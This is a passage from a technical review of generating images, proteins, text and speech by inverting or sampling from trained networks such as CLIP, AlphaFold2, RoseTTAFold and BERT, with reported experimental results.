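| Decoder trained with all three terms | 55% | 48% |

The blurry decoder's pictures come closest to the original pixels, but AlexNet gives them codes nearly as far from the original's code as an unrelated photograph's. The combined loss does fairly well on both measures and produces much more natural pictures. Leaving out the GAN loss made the pictures very noisy, while leaving out the feature comparison gave sharp pictures that did not show the objects in the original. Even a comparison network with random weights preserved the main features of the image, though AlexNet's trained features worked better.

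Such a decoder still returns only one picture per code. Feeding it extra noise doesn't help, because each code in the training data is paired with a single photograph and the loss doesn't reward variety. Nguyen and colleagues' plug-and-play method produced varied pictures with a decoder of this kind by searching over the codes.

### Matching pictures to captions

Until 2021, the target of an inversion was normally the code of an existing picture. CLIP made it possible to use a sentence. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million pictures and their accompanying text from the internet. For a batch of N pairs, with picture codes uᵢ and caption codes vⱼ, the training computes every similarity

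sᵢⱼ = cos(uᵢ, vⱼ) / τ

where the cosine is 1 for codes that point the same way, and τ is a learned number that sets how sharply the loss separates similar codes. The loss for pair i is

½ [ −log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) − log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

The first term is the cross-entropy for picking the right caption for a picture, and the second is for picking the right picture for a caption. Radford and colleagues first tried to predict the words of each caption, but matching whole captions was far more efficient. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its code with the codes of the class names. CLIP equalled the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's training examples.

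A batch contained 32,768 pairs, and picking one caption out of that many takes 15 bits. An uncompressed 224 by 224 colour picture contains about 1.2 million bits. The code has to work in every batch, so it must hold far more than 15 bits, but the loss doesn't directly reward keeping details that captions don't reflect.

Soon after CLIP's release, people in the open-source community began using it to steer GANs. They kept the generator G fixed and searched over its input z:

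maximise over z: cos(f(G(z)), t)

where f is CLIP's image encoder and t is the code of a sentence. The best-known version, VQGAN-CLIP, became popular for making and editing pictures. According to Fort and Whitaker, its users soon found that randomly altering the picture before each comparison improved the results. CLIP determines the subject in this arrangement, but the generator had already learned from photographs what pictures look like, so the realism of the results says little about CLIP.

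### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker removed the generator. Their method, Direct Ascent Synthesis, searches over the pixels themselves, but it writes the picture as a sum of layers at different resolutions:

I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σᵣ resize₂₂₄(Pᵣ) )

Each layer Pᵣ is a colour image of r by r pixels, with r ranging from 1 to 224. The method enlarges all the layers to full size and adds them, using the tanh function to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. The search changes all the layers at once to raise cos(f(I), u), the cosine similarity between the code f(I) of the resulting picture I and the code u of a sentence or another picture.

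The extra layers change the path of the search but not which picture scores best, since the finest layer could produce any of these pictures by itself. The 1 by 1 layer has one value per colour, which affects all 50,176 pixels, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients at those pixels (ignoring the tanh). If every pixel's gradient points towards a brighter picture, one step on this layer brightens the picture 50,176 times as much as the same step on the finest layer. If the gradients alternate in sign from pixel to pixel, as they do for a fine pattern, they cancel and the layer hardly changes. The search therefore settles broad shapes and colours much faster than fine patterns.

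The rest of the procedure is short:

1. Create 32 altered copies of the current picture, shifting each by up to 56 pixels in either direction and adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The search works on a 336 by 336 picture so that the shifts don't run off the edge.
2. Compare each copy with the target using three CLIP models, one from OpenAI and two from the open-source project OpenCLIP.
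3. Combine the gradients and take one step on all the layers. After 100 steps, keep the central 224 by 224 pixels.

Fort and Whitaker generated recognisable images of volcanoes, winter streets, flags and other scenes, each in seconds on a single graphics processor. When the target was the code of an existing picture, the method recovered the picture's main objects, colours and layout, but the details varied between runs.

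These results are surprising because a code constrains a picture so little. The cosine depends only on the direction of a 512-number code, so a perfect match imposes only 511 conditions on the 150,528 pixel values. Matching three models imposes 1,533, which still leaves about 149,000 dimensions in which the picture could change, at least slightly, without affecting the match.

The ablation, a test that leaves out parts of the method, suggests how the search avoids meaningless pictures. Searching over plain pixels gave noise. Adding the altered copies and the three models gave some structure but no coherent scene, and adding the layers gave a natural-looking picture. Fort and Whitaker report that the layers also fail without the altered copies, but that a single model is enough. However, the ablation consists only of example pictures. They give no FID, Inception Score or human ratings for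 any of their results, so readers cannot compare the quality of these pictures with that of other generators.

The only measurement reported is the power spectrum, which describes how strongly brightness varies at each level of detail. In a generated picture, as in natural photographs, the power was roughly inversely proportional to the square of the spatial frequency. This is weak evidence of quality, since random noise can have the same spectrum. The layers also favour coarse patterns whatever the encoder, which may explain much of the result.

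The best-scoring pictures are not always what a user wants. Fort and Whitaker often subtracted a small multiple of the similarity to "Optical Character Recognition", because otherwise CLIP tended to give higher scores to pictures with the requested subject written out in words. They also subtracted similarity to "multiple exposure" to avoid overlapping scenes. Their conclusion that all classifiers and encoders contain the beginnings of a generator is premature, because some of the CLIP models they tried made particularly bad generators for no obvious reason.

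### What the pictures reveal about CLIP

In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) had already used a related search to study what CLIP had learned. Their search also relied on randomly altered copies, and it started at 64 by 64 pixels and increased the resolution twice over 3,400 steps. The pictures could combine ideas that rarely occur together, such as a panda as a mad scientist mixing chemicals. However, the prompt "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced a big kitten chasing a small dog, which suggests that CLIP treats a sentence partly as an unordered set of words.

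To look for gender bias, they made 100 pictures for each of several prompts and had another CLIP model classify the person in each one as a man or a woman.

| Prompt (shortened) | Classified as women, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nurse | 100 |
| Kindergarten teacher | 100 |
| Firefighter | 1 |
| Mechanic | 3 |
| Successful university student | 2 |
| Person with a high-paying job | 4 |
| Person with a low-paying job | 3 |

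High-paying and low-paying jobs gave almost the same result, so the bias in these prompts looks like a general assumption that a person is a man, with exceptions for some occupations.

The numbers probably overstate the bias. If pictures of men score even slightly higher for a prompt, a search for the highest score may produce men nearly every time, whereas a sampler would produce a mixture. The judge was also a CLIP model, so it may respond to patterns in the pictures that people cannot see. When the prompt specified a gender, the judge's classification matched it in at least 98% of cases, but such patterns could also produce those matches.

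Many searches produced sexual imagery. For one actress's name, an automatic filter flagged 94 of 100 pictures made with OpenAI's model, but only 43 of 100 made with a model trained on a different public dataset. This supports Kazemi and colleagues' suspicion that the training data for OpenAI's model contained much sexual material. The filter also flagged pictures for the prompt "A beautiful landscape". None of the 20 words closest to that prompt's code was sexual, but several of those closest to the resulting picture's code were, so the search had added sexual content that the prompt didn't imply. Kazemi and colleagues caution that CLIP may not show these tendencies in normal use.

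### Ordinary and robust CLIP

CLIP's codes can change a lot when a picture hardly seems to change. In *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, Asperti (2026) altered AI-generated paintings by at most 5% of the brightness range. The changes were nearly invisible, but they moved the codes far along the main direction in which the codes of a collection of human and AI-generated paintings vary. One painting's code, which like all the others has a length of 1, moved from 0.03 to 0.43 along this direction.

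Adversarial training reduces this sensitivity, as it does in classifiers. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, continued training CLIP's image encoder φ on ImageNet photographs to lower

max over small δ of ‖φ_original(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

This keeps the code of an altered photograph close to the original encoder's code for the unaltered one. They then inverted both encoders with a plain 500-step search that started from a nearly grey picture and limited only the total change, without altered copies or a smoothness penalty. The ordinary encoder gave noise, while the robust one gave recognisable versions of the original photographs from codes of 640 numbers, with the right subjects, colours and layout and sometimes small text. Different starting points mostly led to small shifts or mirror images, so this search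 also produces little variety.

The robust encoder could also turn captions into recognisable pictures of famous people and paintings. Its extra adversarial training used no captions or labels and kept its codes close to the original ones, so the information about how these people and paintings look most likely came from CLIP's first training. The adversarial training made that information easier to recover by search.

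Croce and colleagues also evaluated the reconstructions with other encoders, including DINO, which was trained on pictures without captions. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the codes of 100 photographs and those of their reconstructions.

| Encoder used for the search | Judged by ordinary CLIP | Judged by robust CLIP | Judged by DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
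| Robust CLIP | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

Each encoder gives its own reconstructions a nearly perfect score, including the ones that look like noise to people. DINO, which was not used in either search, gives clearly higher scores to the robust encoder's reconstructions.

### Where does the realism come from?

A recovered picture may look realistic because of the encoder, a prior built into the search, or a decoder or generator trained on photographs. Telling these apart requires changing one while keeping the others fixed.

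Croce and colleagues ran a nearly complete test of this kind for captions. Besides the plain search, they tried one that compared 32 altered copies of the picture with the caption at every step.

| Encoder | Plain search | Search with altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | Mostly noise | Recognisable pictures with much fine noise |
| Robust CLIP | Recognisable pictures | The clearest pictures |

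In the first row, the same encoder gives noise or a picture depending on the search. The first column shows that the encoder matters too. The two searches also differed in their step rule and length, so the altered copies may not explain the whole difference between the columns.

Kazemi and colleagues also varied the encoder, comparing CLIP models with the same architecture but different training data. The model trained on 400 million image-text pairs produced much better pictures than those trained on 12 million and 15 million. A smoothness penalty or a set of random shifts cannot explain this difference, so the encoder must contribute something. But the comparison rests on a few example pictures, and the datasets differed in content as well as size.

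Direct Ascent Synthesis lacks a comparable test. Its ablation changes the search but always uses trained CLIP models, so it cannot show how much the layers and shifts achieve by themselves. Testing that requires a control encoder with random weights. Because such an encoder does not link words to pictures, a fair test would reconstruct photographs from their codes, with the same layers, shifts, noise and number of steps. If the results had natural colours and smooth regions but no recognisable objects, the objects in the original results would have to come from CLIP's training. Human raters and an unrelated encoder such as DINO could then score both sets of images.

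Even without that control, the method is better evidence about CLIP than VQGAN-CLIP is, because no part of it was trained to produce photographs. The layers and shifts can bias the result towards smooth pictures, but they contain no information about volcanoes or the Swiss flag.

Giving a trained decoder codes that don't come from any photograph helps show how much of a picture's realism comes from the decoder. Dosovitskiy and Brox did this by drawing each of AlexNet's features independently from the values it takes on real photographs. The decoders for the deeper layers still produced somewhat realistic pictures, so that realism must come largely from the decoders. Decoders trained together with their encoders produced much less natural pictures from random codes, probably because their codes contained more information about each photograph, so the decoders didn't have to learn as much about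 what photographs look like in general. Recent generators that run a diffusion model in an encoder's features also need a trained decoder to produce the final picture, so some of its realism may come from the decoder too.

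## Does the approach work for proteins, text and speech?

Generated pictures are hard to judge because the judgment comes from either a person or another network. Proteins allow a stricter test, since a laboratory can make a designed protein and measure whether it folds into the intended shape. A search over a network's inputs can't pass this test by exploiting the network's errors.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. The order of the amino acids, called the sequence, largely determines the three-dimensional structure into which the chain folds. Structure predictors are networks that compute the structure from the sequence. They learn from solved structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public collection. They aren't trained to propose new sequences, but one can use them to find some by searching for sequences that give much more definite predictions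 than others do.

### Searching a structure predictor

Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021), in *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, took the idea from DeepDream. Their predictor, trRosetta, divides the possible distances between two amino acids into 37 bins and gives a probability for each bin. It does this for every pair in the chain, and treats several angles the same way. Random sequences give vague predictions, since almost none of them would fold into a definite shape. The search looks for a sequence that maximises

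F = KL(P ‖ Q) − KL(f ‖ f_PDB)

P is trRosetta's prediction, and Q is that of a background network trained on the same structures without seeing their amino acids. The first term, averaged over all pairs, is large when the sequence allows much sharper predictions than the protein's length alone would. If Q spreads its probability evenly over four bins and P puts everything in one of them, the pair contributes log 4, or about 1.39. If P equals Q, the pair contributes nothing. The second term compares the frequencies f of the 20 amino acids with those in the PDB. It is a weak, hand-made prior over sequences because it ignores the order of the amino acids.

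The search uses no gradients. It starts from a random chain of 100 amino acids, replaces one of them at random, and accepts the change with probability

min(1, exp((F_new − F_old) / T))

The temperature T starts at 0.1 and halves every 5,000 steps over a run of 40,000 steps. A change that lowers F by 0.1 has a 37% chance of being accepted at first and almost no chance at the end, so the search can escape poor solutions early on.

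Anishchenko and colleagues ran it 2,000 times. Different starting points led to different proteins, with sequences unrelated to natural ones. The new proteins' predicted structures were more regular than those of natural proteins of the same length, with longer helices and fewer loops. As with pictures, the search seems to return idealised examples.

Anishchenko and colleagues ranked the designs, discarded some after looking at them, and had bacteria produce 129 proteins. Of these, 27 (21%) could be purified as single molecules or small clusters and had the expected mix of helices and sheets. They determined three structures in detail. Two deviated from the predicted backbone by about 1.8 and 2.5 ångströms. The third deviated by 3.7 ångströms overall, although each half matched more closely. For comparison, neighbouring amino acids are about 3.8 ångströms apart.

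Many of the proteins stuck together because they had water-repelling amino acids on their surfaces. Natural proteins often have patches of these amino acids where they attach to partners, and trRosetta was trained on many such proteins. When Anishchenko and colleagues replaced the water-repelling amino acids in some of the designs that clumped, the proteins stayed separate.

### Good predictions, bad proteins

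Protein searches can produce adversarial examples, even though changing one amino acid is a much bigger step than changing a pixel imperceptibly. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) used AlphaFold2, a more accurate predictor, to search for sequences whose copies would join into a symmetrical ring. They scored each sequence on AlphaFold2's confidence and a measure of symmetry. They then tried to produce 150 designs with confident predictions. Hardly any dissolved in useful amounts, and none of the few that did had both the right size and the right mix of helices and sheets.

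They suspected that the search had overfitted to AlphaFold2, as input searches do to image classifiers. A second predictor, an updated version of RoseTTAFold, supported this by making confident predictions for few of the original sequences. It served as a check, much as DINO did for the noise-like pictures that matched CLIP's codes.

The remedy was to keep the predicted shapes and replace the sequences. Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues (2022) introduced ProteinMPNN in *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*. The model takes a protein's backbone and proposes amino acids one at a time. Given the backbones of natural proteins, it chose the original amino acid 52.4% of the time, compared with 32.9% for Rosetta, an older physics-based method.

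A structure predictor estimates p(structure | sequence), and maximising that can produce extreme sequences, like the three-metre humans in Fleuret's example. ProteinMPNN instead estimates p(sequence | structure), so its sequences resemble those of natural proteins with such a structure. It also needs far fewer attempts. Wicky and colleagues generated 24 to 48 sequences per backbone and checked them with AlphaFold2, whereas each search had run AlphaFold2 hundreds of times, with many more chances to exploit its errors.

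Of 96 redesigned proteins, 71 dissolved well, and the median yield rose from 9 to 247 milligrams per litre. A first test found the right size for 50 of them, and a stricter test confirmed the intended number of copies for at least 21. Seven crystal structures deviated from the designs by a median of only 0.6 ångströms. So the search had found shapes that real proteins can adopt, and most of the failures came from the sequences. *AlphaDesign* (2025), which also searches AlphaFold, calls sequence redesign crucial.

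### BindCraft

BindCraft, published in 2025, applies these lessons to binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target and could, for instance, block a virus. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* (2026) describes three stages:

1. Start from a random sequence and use a version of AlphaFold2 trained on protein complexes to predict how the binder and its target fit together. Follow the gradient with respect to the binder's sequence to improve the confidence of the prediction and the contacts between the two proteins.
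2. Keep the amino acids that touch the target, and let a version of ProteinMPNN trained for soluble proteins replace the others.
3. Check the result with a version of AlphaFold2 that has never seen complexes, and discard designs that fail this or other tests.

Gradients need continuous inputs, so such searches usually let each position hold a mixture of amino acids and settle on one later.

Between 10% and 100% of the designs bound in the laboratory, depending on the target, according to *Structural T‐Cell Receptor Analysis in the Age of Machine Learning* (2026). These rates include only designs that had already passed the filters, so they don't measure how often the search alone succeeds.

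A protein can fold correctly and still not attach to its target, so a confident fold prediction can't replace a binding experiment. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association Revealed by De Novo SARS-CoV‑2* (2026) re-examined binders that had failed. AlphaFold2 predicted their folds about as confidently as those of ten successful binders from another group.

### Retraining the predictor instead

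*De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (Watson, Juergens and colleagues, 2023) introduces RFdiffusion, which starts from the weights of RoseTTAFold and trains them further to remove noise. In training, the amino acids of a natural structure are randomly shifted and rotated in up to 200 steps, and the network learns to predict the original structure. To design a protein, one starts with amino acids in random positions, lets the network predict a finished structure, moves the amino acids partway towards it, adds some fresh noise, and repeats. This produces only a backbone, and ProteinMPNN then typically proposes eight sequences for it.

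Watson and colleagues also tested how much the pretrained RoseTTAFold weights contributed. Results were much worse when they trained from scratch for the same length of time, and also when they used RoseTTAFold as a denoiser without the extra training. Within that training budget, the model therefore needed both the pretraining on structure prediction and the training on the new objective.

The researchers used RFdiffusion to make 95 binder designs for each of five targets, and 19% bound, roughly a hundred times the rate of their earlier Rosetta-based method. They attribute about a tenfold improvement to RFdiffusion and another tenfold to filtering the designs with AlphaFold2.

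They also compared it with searching RoseTTAFold, using AlphaFold2 to judge the results.

| Test | Search | RFdiffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Time to generate a protein of 100 amino acids | About 8.5 minutes | As little as 11 seconds |
| Problems solved, out of 25 (build a protein around a given functional part) | 15 | 23 |

In 17 of the 23 problems that RFdiffusion solved, the success rate was higher when the sampler added no noise. In image generators, leaving out noise can make samples cartoonish or blurry. A similar loss of variety may help a protein designer, because a regular, idealised protein can be easier to fold than a typical one.

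*Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design* (2026) nonetheless reports that search methods have so far outperformed generative models at designing binders, though they need more computing. One proposed reason is that the search optimises the same kind of score that is later used to choose which designs to keep. Published success rates are hard to compare because they measure different things. RFdiffusion's 19% is the share of individual designs that bound. *BoltzGen* (2025) reports 80% for a later generative model on protein binders, which means that for four of the five targets, at least one of 20 designs worked.

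### Sampling sentences from BERT

BERT, a text encoder that Google released in 2018, learned by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. In its training, about 15% of the words in a passage were hidden. This gives it probabilities for a missing word but no obvious way to write a sentence. Wang and Cho (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, used Gibbs sampling, a standard method that redraws one variable at a time:

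1. Start with 40 blanks.
2. Pick a position at random and blank it out.
3. Compute BERT's probabilities for that position, given everything else, and draw one of the 100 most probable words.
4. Put the word in and repeat many times.

BERT can generate text without extra training. One sample began "the nearest regional centre is alemanno, with another connection to potenza and maradona", which reads like an encyclopedia but makes little sense. Three people rated the fluency of each of 100 samples per model on a four-point scale. The smaller BERT averaged 2.65 and the larger one 2.37. GPT, which writes from left to right and is about the size of the smaller BERT, averaged 2.80. BERT's sentences were much more varied than GPT's, and about as varied as real ones.

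Wang and Cho also measured perplexity, which is lower when another language model predicts a text better. It was 279 for the smaller BERT's text and 154 for GPT's, but 314 for sentences from real novels. Bland text apparently gets a lower perplexity, so the human ratings are better evidence.

### The missing joint distribution

If all the conditional probabilities used in Gibbs sampling come from one joint distribution over sentences, the samples eventually follow that distribution. Wang and Cho believed they had found such a distribution by adding up BERT's logits for all the words in a sentence. Cho later explained the mistake in *BERT has a Mouth and must Speak, but it is not an MRF*. A word affects the sum through its own logit and also through the logits of every other word, because BERT uses it as context for them. BERT's probabilities for a position leave out this second effect, so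 they may not come from any joint distribution.

Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021), in *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis–Hastings*, give a counter-example with two words, each either a or b. The second word strongly predicts the first, but knowing the first doesn't help predict the second. This is impossible in a joint distribution, where dependence goes both ways.

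For example, suppose the model makes the first word equal to the second with probability 0.9, but always draws the second word by a fair coin toss. The two words match 90% of the time after updating the first word, and 50% of the time after updating the second. If we pick the word to update at random, they match 70% of the time in the long run, which agrees with neither rule. If we alternate, the result depends on which word we updated last.

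Such conflicts can arise because a masked model supplies more numbers than a joint distribution needs. A joint distribution over these two words has three free numbers, since its four probabilities must add up to one. A left-to-right model supplies exactly three, one for the first word and two for the second (one for each possible first word). A masked model supplies four, two for each word (one for each possible value of the other word). *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) shows that the excess also exists for longer texts and larger vocabularies, so the model's structure doesn't force its answers to agree.

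Goyal and colleagues repaired the sampler by treating the negative sum of logits as an energy E(x), much as JEM does with a classifier's logits. BERT proposes a new word at position t, which turns the sentence x into x′, and the sampler accepts it with probability

min(1, exp(E(x) − E(x′)) · p(xₜ | rest) / p(x′ₜ | rest))

This rule, called Metropolis–Hastings, makes the samples follow the distribution defined by E in the long run, but computing the energy requires running BERT once for every word. BERT's training never fitted that distribution to whole real sentences, so correct sampling doesn't guarantee good text. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) instead takes pairs of words and derives joint distributions close to the model's probabilities. The probabilities from these joint distributions sometimes predicted words better than the model's original ones, which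 suggests that the inconsistencies in the original ones are partly errors.

### Training with different numbers of blanks

Starting from 40 blanks is also very different from BERT's training, where most words were visible. Amador Díaz López (2026) measured the effect in *BERT Is Already a Denoiser*. He hid part of a passage and let an unaltered BERT fill in the words it was most confident about first, never changing a word once it was in place.

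| Share of words hidden | Hidden words recovered | Four-word phrases that were repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 61.0% | 1.1% |
| 45% | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 24.4% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 5.0% | 36.7% |
| 100% | 1.9% | 62.4% |

The repetitive text at the bottom was the easiest for GPT-2, an early left-to-right model, to predict, so this is another case where the most probable output is a poor sample. Wang and Cho got more sensible sentences from the same kind of start because they drew words at random and kept revising them. The collapse therefore comes from the greedy filling rule as well as from BERT.

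Masked diffusion makes the fully blank page part of the training. For each passage x, one draws a masking rate t between 0 and 1, hides each word with probability t to get xₜ, and minimises

average over t and x of [ (1/t) Σ over hidden words of −log p(xᵢ | xₜ) ]

The factor 1/t compensates for the smaller number of hidden words at low masking rates. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes the weighted loss as BERT's loss averaged over all masking rates. This loss is also an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, so training fits a distribution over whole passages. The model samples from that distribution by starting with a fully masked passage and gradually filling it in. The bound holds even if the model's predictions don't agree across every order in which the words could be filled in.

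Filling several blanks at once can still produce mismatches such as "she sell", because the model chooses each word independently of the others. Many current systems therefore blank out doubtful words and fill them in again. Kuleshov and colleagues list masked diffusion models with up to 100 billion parameters, but these were trained to generate, so they provide little evidence of what an encoder trained for another purpose can do.

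Zhou, Chen and Tong (2026) offer more direct evidence in *dLLM*. They turned ModernBERT, a recent encoder of the BERT type, into a chatbot without changing its architecture. They trained it on a set of instructions and replies, masking varying fractions of the replies. The resulting model can generate text, but it is weak by current standards. The larger version scored 29.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%, compared with 22.9% for GPT-2 and 35.0% for Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a small left-to-right chatbot. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, it scored 25.6%, compared with 18.2% for the Qwen chatbot.

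Amador Díaz López distinguished learning to give one of the answer choices from learning to pick the correct one. Without further training, BERT scored 4.2% on MMLU, well below guessing, because 80.8% of its outputs matched none of the four choices. After training on masked answers, including heavily masked ones, only 15.8% failed to match, and the score rose to 24.6%, still no better than guessing. So the training mainly taught BERT to produce one of the choices. RoBERTa-large, an encoder with better pretraining, reached 33.8% after the same training. The number of blanks depended on the length of the correct answer, which may have given a small hint.

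DiffusionBERT is an earlier model made by retraining BERT with an explicit diffusion process. On a paraphrasing task, his trained BERT nearly matched it on one measure of overlap with reference answers (0.583 against 0.585) but scored clearly lower on another (0.163 against 0.242). The two models were trained and sampled differently, so neither comparison shows how much the diffusion process adds.

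### Speech from a digit classifier

*Repurposing a Speech Classifier for Guided Diffusion-Based Speech Generation* (Makarov and Gerkmann, 2026) starts from a classifier for the spoken digits zero to nine. The classifier works on spectrograms, which show how much energy a sound has at each pitch over time, and had been trained to recognise digits with different amounts of added noise.

They froze the classifier and trained a network of 4.4 million parameters to estimate the score function, which a diffusion sampler needs. This network receives the classifier's features h at several layers, along with the gradients

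g = ∂/∂h log Σ_y exp(l_y(x))

The expression after ∂/∂h is JEM's log density without its normalizing constant. The density implied by a classifier can be badly wrong, but here it only guides the new network, which learns from noisy speech how to use it. A separate pretrained network turns the finished spectrogram into sound.

The comparison was with a U-Net, the usual type of network for diffusion, trained from scratch.

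| Generation without a chosen digit | Total parameters | Newly trained | FID | FAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 16.6 million | 16.6 million | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Frozen classifier with features and gradients | 12.3 million | 4.4 million | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Frozen classifier with features only | 11.9 million | 4.0 million | 0.28 | 0.90 |

Lower is better for both distances. The FID here uses features from a speech classifier, so it isn't comparable with image FIDs. It also compares the samples with the training recordings, so a generator could score better by staying close to them. FAD, the Fréchet audio distance, uses a general audio network and compares the samples with test recordings. The U-Net has a slightly lower FAD, so the equal FIDs don't prove equal quality.

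The gradients helped in this test, but their benefit was less clear when Makarov and Gerkmann used classifier guidance to choose the digit. The FID was then 0.03 with the gradients, 0.02 without them and 0.03 for the U-Net.

The researchers also trained the generators on 3% of the data, on the digits 3, 5 and 7 only, or on the digit 4 only. With guidance, the generator built on the classifier had a consistently better FID than the U-Net. However, the classifier had been trained on the full dataset in every case. It guided both generators, but only the one built on it had access to its features. The result shows that those features carry over to digits the generator hasn't seen, but not that the whole system can be built from so little data.

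### What was added, and who checked the result

| Method | Added to the borrowed network | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| trRosetta search | Search, background network, amino-acid frequencies, selection by hand | Laboratory: 27 of 129 folded as expected |
| AlphaFold2 search with redesign | Search, ProteinMPNN | Laboratory: 50 of 96 had the right size |
| BindCraft | Search, partial redesign, filters | Laboratory: 10% to 100% bound, depending on the target |
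| RFdiffusion | Training as a denoiser, ProteinMPNN, AlphaFold2 filter | Laboratory: 19% of binders worked |
| Gibbs sampling from BERT | A sampling procedure | Human ratings: 2.65, against 2.80 for GPT |
| BERT-type encoders with further training | Training on masked answers, a rule for filling blanks | Exam answers and reference texts |
| Speech from a digit classifier | Score network, network that produces the sound | Other networks only, including one that predicts listeners' ratings |

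Gibbs sampling from BERT adds the least to the borrowed network, so the fluency of its text is the clearest evidence of what such a network already contains. When a method involves further training, measuring the borrowed network's contribution requires changing that network. Watson and colleagues did this by removing RoseTTAFold's trained weights. Amador Díaz López compared two borrowed networks of similar size on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, where RoBERTa-large scored 44.2% and BERT scored 30.4%. Makarov and Gerkmann report no test with a randomly initialised classifier, so some of the speech quality might come from the new network's training alone.

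The laboratory tests are the least likely to pass a bad design, but they check only whether individual proteins work, not whether the designs are as varied as natural proteins. Variety hardly matters to an engineer who needs one good binder, which is why input search suits proteins better than photographs. A sampler for text or speech also has to reproduce how often different sentences or voices occur, and testing a single output can't show whether it does.

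## What happens when an encoder or autoencoder is fed noise?

Wang and Cho generated sentences with BERT by sampling from its outputs, without optimizing a score. A similar approach can be used with image networks, by feeding them random noise and looking at the output. A classifier outputs only labels, so any picture has to come from the noise images themselves.

### Averaging the noise behind each label

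Each pixel in a white-noise image is an independent random draw. After a classifier labels many such images, one can average those given the same label. This method comes from research on human perception. *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014) describes how people judge noisy pictures over many trials, and how the noise in the pictures that drew each answer gives an estimate of the template they use.

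For a linear unit, this recovers the template's direction exactly. Suppose the unit answers "yes" when w·x > 0, where w is its weight vector and x is standard normal noise. We can split x into a part along w and a part at right angles to it. The two parts are independent, and the answer depends only on the first, so the second averages to zero:

average of x given w·x > 0 = √(2/π) · w/‖w‖ ≈ 0.8 w/‖w‖

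The average therefore points along the weight vector, and computing it doesn't require access to the weights. However, it takes many images to see this. In a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the template has a typical size of 0.8/28, or about 0.029, per pixel, while averaging n images leaves random variation of 1/√n. The two are equal at about 1,200 images, and with 100,000 images the template is nine times as strong as the remaining noise.

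In structural biology, the same effect causes errors. Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory (2025), in *Structure from Noise*, studied software that picks out patches of a microscope image that resemble a known molecule. When they ran it on pure noise, the averages of the selected patches closely resembled the molecule, entirely because of the rule used to select them.

Deep networks are not linear, so the average is only a rough summary. For instance, if a unit responds equally to a pattern and its negative, the two cancel and the average is blank. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (Borji and Lin, 2019) tried the method on a convolutional network that recognised 99.2% of handwritten test digits. Given a million white-noise images, the network labelled most of them "8". The averages for the digits 0 to 7 were easy to recognise.

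They also used the averages as templates, assigning each test digit to the template with the largest dot product.

| Templates | Test digits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Noise averages from the convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Noise averages from logistic regression (a linear classifier) | 47.6% |
| Average training image of each digit | 63.1% |
| Weights of the logistic regression | 83.8% |

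The averages from logistic regression did not look like digits, yet they classified almost twice as many test digits correctly as the recognisable averages did. A template's resemblance to its class is therefore a poor guide to how much information it contains about that class. Borji and Lin suggest that convolutional networks may extract features as human vision does, but one dataset of centred digits is weak evidence for this.

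The method worked less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the averages did not resemble their classes, although they classified 23.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 28.7% for the averages of the training images. On ImageNet, the best network's averages classified 0.18% correctly, where guessing gives 0.1%. This network assigned none of the million noise images to 564 of the 1,000 classes. The noise images in the ImageNet test were 32 by 32 pixels and were built from patterns found in CIFAR-10 photographs, so the noise was not white.

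Starting from a face makes the task much easier. Song, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, added 20,000 noise patterns to a face halfway between the average man and the average woman. To get a template for each network, they subtracted the average noise in the images it classified as one sex from the average noise in those it classified as the other. They made a template from 16 people's answers in the same way. The template from VGG-Face, a network first trained to identify individuals, had a correlation of 0.73 with the people's template. For AlexNet, first trained on general objects, the correlation was −0.04, even though it classified 89.3% of test faces correctly.

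Adding VGG-Face's template to the neutral face, or subtracting it, gave convincing male and female faces. The template supplied the difference between them, while the neutral face supplied the face itself. Even when the method works, it gives one average per class, so it can't generate varied images.

### Why arbitrary codes decode badly

An autoencoder's decoder D can turn a random code z directly into a picture D(z). This usually fails with an ordinary autoencoder, because the decoder has only learned to handle the codes of real data.

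Training doesn't even determine where these codes lie. Let T be any invertible transformation of the codes. If we replace the encoder E(x) by T(E(x)) and the decoder D(z) by D(T⁻¹(z)), the reconstructions stay exactly the same:

D(T⁻¹(T(E(x)))) = D(E(x))

For example, T could multiply every code by 1,000. Standard normal draws would then all land in a tiny region around the origin, perhaps far from the code of any photograph. This resembles the freedom to add g(x) to a classifier's logits, since in both cases the loss doesn't constrain something that a generator needs.

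Giving the noise the same mean and variance as real codes helps only partly. If the codes form a ring, a normal distribution with the same mean and variance puts much of its probability in the empty middle. Variational and adversarial autoencoders address this by training the encoder to produce codes that match a known prior.

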